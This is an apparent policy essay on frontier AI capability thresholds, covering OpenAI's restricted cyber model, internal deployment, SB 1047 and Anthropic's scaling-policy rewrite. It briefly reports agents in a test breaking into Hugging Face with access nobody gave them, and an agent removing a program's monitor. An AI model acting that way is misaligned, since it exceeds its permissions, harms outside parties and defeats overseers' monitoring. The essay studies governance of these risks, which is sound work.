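Nine weeks after the release, OpenAI introduced a version of Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits researchers set. At first, only a few approved customers could use it, all of them in Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as simulated attacks.

Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use the exploits to take complete control of it. The researchers also found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, soon began releasing fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out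 that every figure comes from OpenAI's own tests.

If OpenAI had withheld the model completely, nobody would have used it to find the Firefox flaws, and an attacker might have found them first. But a list of hundreds of unrepaired Linux flaws is dangerous until the maintainers have fixed them and users have installed the fixes. Until then, giving a few vetted defenders access to the model is a reasonable compromise.

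### Did the rule work?

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, wrote that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. A good deal supports this favourable reading. OpenAI acted on a doubt, 25 days before it had a firm answer, and it classed Astra as Critical even though its outside tester had not seen the model compromise a fully hardened target. The company lost research time and computing power to the delay, and accepted that the new checks would sometimes interrupt customers doing legitimate work. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the American government of its plans.

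The rule also limited what the public could do with Astra after the pause. Customers without special access still could not use it to write exploits after 3 September.

Critics can reply that OpenAI controlled every step. It wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and designed the safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public has seen only a summary of the report behind that recommendation, though there are good reasons to keep some details from attackers. No outsider had the power to block the release, and only 27 days passed between the first warning and the launch.

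OpenAI's 2023 framework would have allowed the release only if safeguards had brought Astra's score down to "medium". The current standard is vaguer and leaves much more to the company's judgement.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the way it restricted Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Three days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI announced a new security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the two Daybreak tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The safety concern can still be sincere, because defenders do need such tools. But a company loses less by restricting a model if it can sell special access than if it has to leave the model unsold.

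It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it cited both the attack and the doubt about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It had not published a launch date to compare with 3 September. The threshold's clearest effects were the stricter controls on Astra, the monitoring of all its tool use and the limits on public access.

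The events since the launch also don't prove that the safeguards were sufficient. On 9 September OpenAI revised Astra's system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Later that month it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, so it was giving the model more autonomy less than four weeks after the release. In October an Astra agent removed a program's monitor. None of this is the severe harm that the threshold is meant to prevent, but three months without such harm is weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because a catastrophe could be rare even if they were not.

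The rule changed what OpenAI's engineers and customers could do, and the expensive delays it caused are evidence against critics who call it a publicity exercise. But it has been tested only in an easy case, where OpenAI believed it could fix the problem in a few weeks and did so to its own satisfaction. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would hold a model back for a year if the safeguards kept failing while a rival's product was already on sale.

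### The gap inside the company

Limits on public access don't restrict how a developer uses a model before launch. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment. A company has good reason to use its best model for its own research first, possibly for months, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

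They describe two ways internal use could go wrong. An AI system that does much of a company's research might pursue aims that nobody intended and use its access to gain resources or influence its successors. Or the system might work as intended and speed up the company's progress so much that a few people gain enormous power before any government notices. They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what, and share key information with governments.

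Internal use of an agent carries less risk of misuse by strangers than public use, because the users are few, known and easy to supervise. But if the agent acts against people's wishes, internal use can be more dangerous, since a company's own agents may work on its training code, its security systems and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe. A customer's agent normally has no access to any of these.

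OpenAI's new rules for Astra fill part of the gap. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of any model rated Critical, and the tests before internal use are the kind of measure Stix and colleagues want. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, one level below Critical, and the company never planned to release the model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI described most of Astra's internal controls in August, before the launch. The system card also disclosed the tests before internal use, but a company may never publish a system card for a model it doesn't launch.

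The gap is widest when a model helps to build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a compulsory wait before that step, but OpenAI still decides the timing itself. On 28 August, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that the current version was Critical. It had put new security requirements in place first, but no one outside the company had to approve them.

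OpenAI also expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A model with that job would be part of the safeguards on its own successors. The invented company could therefore add a release condition for internal use, keeping its agent in the sealed laboratory until outside specialists had tested the safeguards on the company's own network. The agent would need a further test before it could work on training code or monitors. These tests would somewhat delay the company's use of every new model, including its engineers' use of the agent to improve the safeguards.

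## The objection that thresholds are premature

Each test that a developer must pass before it uses or sells an agent costs time, and many critics think AI is too new for rules that impose such costs. People who call capability thresholds premature usually combine several of these claims:

1. The danger is speculative, and ordinary institutions will adapt to AI.
2. The science is too weak to support a legal limit.
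3. Delay harms people who need the withheld systems.
4. Developers learn to control agents by releasing them.
5. Early rules set the limit in the wrong place and protect the largest companies.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the rest. For example, the head of security at a hospital might worry about delay without thinking that the danger is speculative.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

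For example, when American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, they could have chosen another additive, but nobody had measured what years of low exposure did to children. By the time researchers had measured this, carmakers and refiners had built their products around leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

Supporters of capability thresholds conclude that a rule should come before hospitals and payment systems depend on agents. But critics can use the same dilemma to argue against an early rule, because its makers don't yet know what they are regulating. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that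 criminals would use it to hide their messages. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, which does not in itself favour early or late rules. Legislators can easily correct a law that expires after two years unless they renew it, and a developer can easily end a 50-customer trial run on its own servers. A permanent ban is much harder to correct, and nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

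### Is the danger speculative?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for trusting ordinary institutions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations are slow to change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. Nuclear war is different, because more observation now probably wouldn't settle whether it will happen.

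People who think thresholds are premature are not very worried about misalignment, because they expect organisations to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off long before giving it anything important to do. To prevent misuse, they would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive than restrict models. Email filters stop phishing better than limits on what a model may write, since a model can't tell a fraudulent message from ordinary marketing.

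The July attack on Hugging Face is awkward for this argument. OpenAI's agents were still in a test, where a system is supposed to prove itself, and they did the damage with access nobody had given them. Nearly ten weeks passed between their first message and the security alert, so their misbehaviour did not lead to an immediate shutdown either. But ordinary institutions did some of what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after the break-in, and OpenAI then strengthened its monitoring.

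The asteroid example also helps the case for thresholds. Astronomers could keep measuring YR4 without making a collision more likely, but a developer that releases an agent to find out whether it is dangerous creates the risk it is trying to measure. That is a good reason to test the agent before releasing it.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology may have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier ones. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

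Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified how far their argument reaches, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had asked whether AI was normal and favoured stronger government action. They replied that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Restricting access might help, but they estimate that the benefit would last a few months at most, because widely available models are so close behind the best ones.

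In the July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, he wrote that full automation of this process could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and called it "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than thresholds for compute or harm. This target is close to the companies' thresholds for automated AI research.

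Agents have already carried out attacks on computer networks, so it is wrong to call such attacks speculative. The word is still fair for a catastrophe in which AI systems permanently escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a few months' delay does little good unless hospitals and power companies use the time to improve their defences.

### Can the science support a legal limit?

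A company can rewrite its own threshold in a week, but a legislature may take years to change one set in law, and a court must be able to tell whether a developer has broken that law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but forecasters of AI risk have neither kind of evidence, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

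Capability tests avoid part of this problem, because testers record what an agent did instead of estimating the chance of a disaster. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest mock network in all twelve runs, and even someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can accept that result. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn little about the real world from test results without context. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which did not show that it could practise law. Similarly, AISI's network had no defenders, so Astra's success there did not show that it could take over a defended network.

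Lawmakers often set exact limits on risks that rise gradually. Most American states set the drink-driving limit at 0.08% blood alcohol, although a driver at 0.079% is about as dangerous as one at 0.081%. Decades of crash records support that limit, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. A law can avoid an exact number by requiring reasonable care, as negligence law does for surgeons and builders, but developers may then learn exactly what it requires only after someone sues.

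The scientific objection is strongest for biology, where Anthropic found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", and for automated research, where METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. It is much weaker for attacks on networks. Legislators could start with a legal threshold for those attacks and let a regulator revise it every year. Until the tests for biology and automated research improve, they could require only that developers run them and publish the results.

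### Patients and defenders

A research agent might help scientists find a new drug sooner. Suppose the drug would save 12,000 lives a year. If it arrives three months late, 3,000 people die who would have lived.

Whether withholding the agent for three months delays the drug depends on what slows medical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the view that the main obstacle is clinical trials, which take years. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding another one three months earlier may save nobody. If none are waiting, patients may get the new drug a full three months later. Kapoor and colleagues want to make trials faster, and if they succeed, withholding a useful research agent will lead to more deaths than it would now.

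The harm to people who defend computer systems is easier to see. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and has fixed them all. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* describes another flaw that had remained in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, despite extensive human review and automated testing. If Anthropic had kept Mythos in a sealed laboratory, these flaws might still be open to any attacker who found them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that training models to be useless at finding flaws would deprive defenders of a tool without stopping determined attackers, who can train their own models.

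However, finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect that the owners of some systems, such as old banking and airline networks, will not fix flaws fast enough, and that a few years of constant hacking may follow. Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that the model shifts the advantage towards attackers.

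If they are right, delaying the public release protects people, provided that defenders already have the model. Suppose Mozilla's programmers could repair 30 flaws a week. They would need about nine weeks to repair all 271, and an immediate public release would let attackers use the model to look for the flaws that were still unrepaired. Once Mozilla has made the repairs and users have installed them, further delay does little to protect Firefox.

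The harm to defenders is a decisive objection to withholding a security agent from everyone, but only a partial objection to limited release. The objection remains serious for organisations that are not invited to take part. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often cannot defend themselves. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, but a small hospital may have nobody who could use them. Vetted security firms could run the agent for the hospital, which would then get the repairs without needing an account.

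### Learning by releasing

Some faults appear only in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning is too late to help. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long.

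A developer that withholds an agent until it fully understands the controls may be waiting for evidence that only use can provide. The usual reply is that the developer can learn from a limited release. Self-driving car companies learned on real roads while regulators could revoke their licences. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive rival, Cruise, fell behind, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was in large part because Cruise lost its licence.

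How much we can learn from a limited release depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose 500 approved customers each give an agent 20 tasks a day, for a total of 10,000. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 95% chance that it will appear within three days. If it occurs once in ten million tasks, it would take more than eight years to reach the same chance. A public release with ten million tasks a day would probably reveal the rarer fault in three days, but only by letting it happen. That is a sensible way to find minor faults, such as occasional errors in invoices, but a terrible way to find out that an agent sometimes attacks hospitals.

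Approved customers also behave differently from the public. A bank's security team is unlikely to try to make an agent write ransomware, so developers learn little about misuse from a limited release. Specialists have to imitate criminals instead, and they may miss some of the methods real criminals would use.

Critics are right that laboratory tests are not enough, so a developer should make a limited release one of the steps towards meeting its release condition. The developer still needs evidence from safeguards and tests for dangers that are too rare or too severe to learn about through a limited release.

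### Wrong limits and protected companies

Laws tend to fix categories that later make little sense. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it treats software that reads scanned forms like software that rejects claims. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) similarly criticizes rules that treat AI as a single thing without distinguishing where the risk lies. This is a good objection to thresholds based on compute, but it is weaker against a threshold based on the ability to break into networks, which covers a specific dangerous ability in any industry.

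Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If tests and audits cost $5 million, they add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.05% to the cost of a $10 billion one. Narayanan and Kapoor think a concentrated market is itself dangerous, because a flaw in one widely used model exposes every product built on it. Fewer companies would also mean fewer researchers with the deep access that safety research needs.

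David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses the companies of wanting this result. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he sees a political motive behind the panic. Axios reported in December that he had called Dario Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but also opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

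Sacks has also argued that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company can slow the development of its own systems without permission, but it cannot make its rivals do the same.

A rule may be good even if the companies that support it have selfish motives, so it is better to judge the rule by who has to pay for it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers that make less than $500 million lighter reporting duties, according to the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But an exemption based on size could miss a small company with a very dangerous agent. A fairer rule would apply to every agent above the capability threshold, and the government could pay for small companies' tests.

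The risk of regulatory capture is a strong reason to keep developers from writing their own legal thresholds and to review those thresholds often. Delaying the thresholds would be a poor response to that risk, because today's largest developers may have even more influence in five years.

### California's SB 1047

Many of these arguments came up in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some modified versions of them.

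| Stage | What a developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol |
| Before use or release | Assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it |
| Every year from 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| After a safety incident | Tell the state's attorney general within 72 hours |

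Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm, the developer could not release the model or use it internally, except to train or evaluate it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

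The bill therefore used compute to decide which models to examine and risk to decide which to withhold. It had no capability threshold. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that legislators passed it in August 2024 over opposition from OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley. OpenAI's opposition is evidence that large developers do not welcome every rule of this kind, although a company can oppose one rule and still try to shape another.

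Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but gave several reasons for rejecting this bill.

Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". A law aimed at the largest developers would have covered the first models known to take over AISI's mock networks, but smaller models are catching up quickly. Newsom later signed the 2025 law, SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

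Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment and would impose strict standards on even basic functions. The July attack weakened this objection because it began in a supposedly isolated test. The bill's ban on risky use exempted evaluations, so it would not have stopped that test, but the developer's security duties would still have applied.

Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy", and the companies' frequent changes to their own thresholds support his view. But his objection to SB 1047 was weaker than it sounds, because a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, and developers would have written their own safety protocols.

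Newsom also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. This was probably his best reason for the veto in 2024. AISI's tests and the July attack have since given legislators much of that evidence, at least for cyberattacks.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. It required large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but did not ban them from releasing a dangerous model. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should first reduce uncertainty, for example by requiring transparency and reports of harmful events.

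But SB 53 lacks some of the early warning that SB 1047 would have required. According to the committee's later analysis, amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. SB 1047 would have covered incidents that only raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Under that bill, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' early misconduct before they attacked Hugging Face, though it could have argued that the risk was not yet high enough. Newsom's reasons justified rejecting the ban on release better than they justified losing these reports.

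### What would count against each side

The dispute over timing is partly about facts, so later events could change which side is more persuasive.

| Question | Evidence against the critics | Evidence against supporters of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger speculative? | Agents cause mass casualties or economic disaster despite ordinary defences | Open-weight models match Astra's hacking ability for two years without a rise in serious attacks |
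| Can tests support a law? | Independent laboratories test the same agents and agree on which have crossed a threshold | The laboratories often disagree, or agents below the threshold cause as much severe harm as those above it |
| Does delay do more harm than good? | Vetted defenders repair most serious flaws before attackers get similar models | Attackers often use flaws that excluded hospitals could have found with a withheld agent |
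| Can developers learn enough from limited release? | Limited releases reveal most serious faults | Most serious faults appear only after general release |
| Do the rules protect large companies? | New companies keep reaching the frontier under the rules | Only the companies that helped to write the rules can afford to follow them |

No single result would settle the matter. If serious attacks did not rise, for example, that might be because defenders had used the delay well.

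Kapoor and colleagues plan to test their view by regularly asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, and agents could also choose and run the research that improves their successors, it would be harder to argue that institutions will have decades to adapt.

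## Whether one developer can keep the rule while rivals do not

A developer may accept that it should withhold a dangerous agent but doubt that it can afford to, because a rival could release a similar agent first and take its customers. Whether this doubt is justified depends on how each company's choice affects the other's results.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two companies each have a new agent and must decide whether to hold it back until its safeguards work or release it without waiting. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, and the other's payoffs mirror them.

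| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing, perhaps because racing risks a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each company therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both do best if both hold back. Economists call this an assurance game, because each company will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will.

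If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half. With more rivals, each has to be more likely to hold back. If five rivals decide independently and a single racer is enough to spoil the result, that probability has to be about 87% for each rival (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

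If a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a company certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. A penalty of more than 1 unit for racing would solve it, because each company would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival did.

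Companies that face the same choice with every new model have another reason to hold back. Suppose each knows that if it races once, the other will race from then on. Racing gains 1 unit now but loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is better if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This works only if the companies can see who raced. It also fails if winning one round puts a company permanently ahead, for example because its AI automates research so well that nobody can catch up.

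Frontier AI has features of both games. If an agent escaped human control, the company that built it would probably suffer too, so a company that takes this danger seriously has reason to prefer joint restraint. If criminals use an agent to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on outsiders while the developer keeps its sales, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Companies also disagree about how large the dangers are, so one may value racing alone at 3 and another at 5. The second company will race, and the first then does better by racing too.

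Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down if Anthropic did. He may be too pessimistic about the few leading American companies, whose senior staff signed the July letter asking for tools to slow down together. But he is probably right about the field as a whole, which includes companies that have made no promises.

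### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the clearest case of a company deciding it could not keep the rule alone. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind.

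The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, the company will keep at least its existing protections against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The stricter measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, are now mostly recommendations to the industry.

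Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said in its announcement that the political climate had turned against regulation. It cited the research organisation RAND to show how hard the strictest safeguards would be for one company to implement. RAND had judged that its own highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

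Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old design. If risk assessors had found that a model crossed a high threshold, the company could have had to stop for years, so they were under pressure to find that it had not. He also thinks the promised safeguards could have taken up effort that would have reduced risk more elsewhere.

In the new policy, Anthropic also adopted three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

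| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When the promise does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall | When even one of these competitors cannot make the argument |
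| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | When matching it would cost Anthropic more |

The promises to delay don't cover an important case, which is roughly what a close race would produce. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are a month behind, one careful and one careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor has a strong argument. By November 2026, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and its best public model and OpenAI's were close together at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

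In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where neither promise applies. According to the current policy, it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. The clarification is welcome, but it gives a rival little assurance, because Anthropic alone would decide whether to pause.

### What the old promise was worth

Anthropic's earlier promise always included an exception. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later it broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. METR had recommended this general kind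 of exception from the start.

Williams and Freund conclude that the rewrite mainly changed Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will add stricter ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In an assurance game, the result can depend on how the companies start. With the same payoffs, two companies will both hold back if each does so until the other races, but both will race if each waits for proof of the other's restraint before holding back. But a company that starts by holding back does badly if its rival is already racing, and Anthropic expected to face rivals like that.

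In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change to its policy before breaking it. He still considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, which makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He argues that under the second version a rival had to move first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else.

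Part of the dispute is about whether Anthropic ever made such a promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. But he says that the company could always revise the policy, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, so he has an interest in the matter. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, was more critical of the company. He wrote that its staff had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

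The broken promise matters beyond Anthropic's reputation because it can change whether a rival holds back. In the two-company example, a rival that gives Anthropic a 60% chance of holding back does better by holding back too. If the rewrite lowers that estimate to 40%, the rival does better by racing. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the promise gave false assurance, because the company would have abandoned it under pressure and a rival who believed it might have held back alone.

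Williams and Freund largely take this view. They compare three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and using the exit, or dropping it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their first reaction to the change was negative, and they still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway would not have the same effect.

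Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone to warn others might one day be the best choice. But he expects a long period in which nobody can show clearly that a model is either safe or dangerous, and he thinks a pause then would look like a false alarm. He has a point about biology, where the evidence is still ambiguous. His argument is weaker for hacking, because a company that paused after an agent had broken into another company's servers would have plenty of evidence.

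Anthropic was right to drop a promise it did not intend to honour, but it should have stated the conditions much more clearly in 2023. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong about the company if it ever pauses for an extended period despite significant harm to itself.

### OpenAI's exit and the other frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added an exception of its own, under which the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew immediate criticism.

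Under the framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has acted in this way and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

The duty to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's prevents companies that both accept it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the market, which may have no such rule. If that company's safeguards stopped 20% of dangerous requests, a developer could lower its own rate from 99% to 25% and still meet this condition. The only remaining limit would be OpenAI's judgement about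 the overall risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also has to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement each time this changes a decision, so OpenAI could take its rivals' conduct into account without formally using the exit.

Other companies' promises to stop are mostly weak too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage AI risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked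 it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

One criterion was whether the company would halt development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. No company scored above 50%, the mark for a moderately good policy with important gaps.

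| Developer | Score for halting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Promises to halt development at the Critical level, but not to withdraw a model already in use |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 50% | Promises to pause training, but is vaguer about models already in use |
| Meta | 50% | Stops only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 50% | Says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down |
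| The other eight | 25% or less | Mostly no clear, binding commitment |

Anthropic would probably score lower on this criterion today, because the study graded a policy Anthropic has since rewritten. Meta's wording has the same weakness as the companies' exits, since a model cannot "uniquely" enable an attack once a rival has released a similar model.

The study measured what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety document, although it had committed to sharing test results. A company can also do better than its written commitments, and OpenAI's brief pause on some of its work on Astra suggests that voluntary rules can bind. The scores also depend partly on judgement, and SaferAI helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Even so, these documents give a rival little reason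 to be confident that the others would stop.

### Marginal risk

The exits depend on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's system adds to what others have already created. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used the idea to defend the rewrite. In a remark quoted by thezvi, he said it made no sense for Anthropic to give up its research while others went ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

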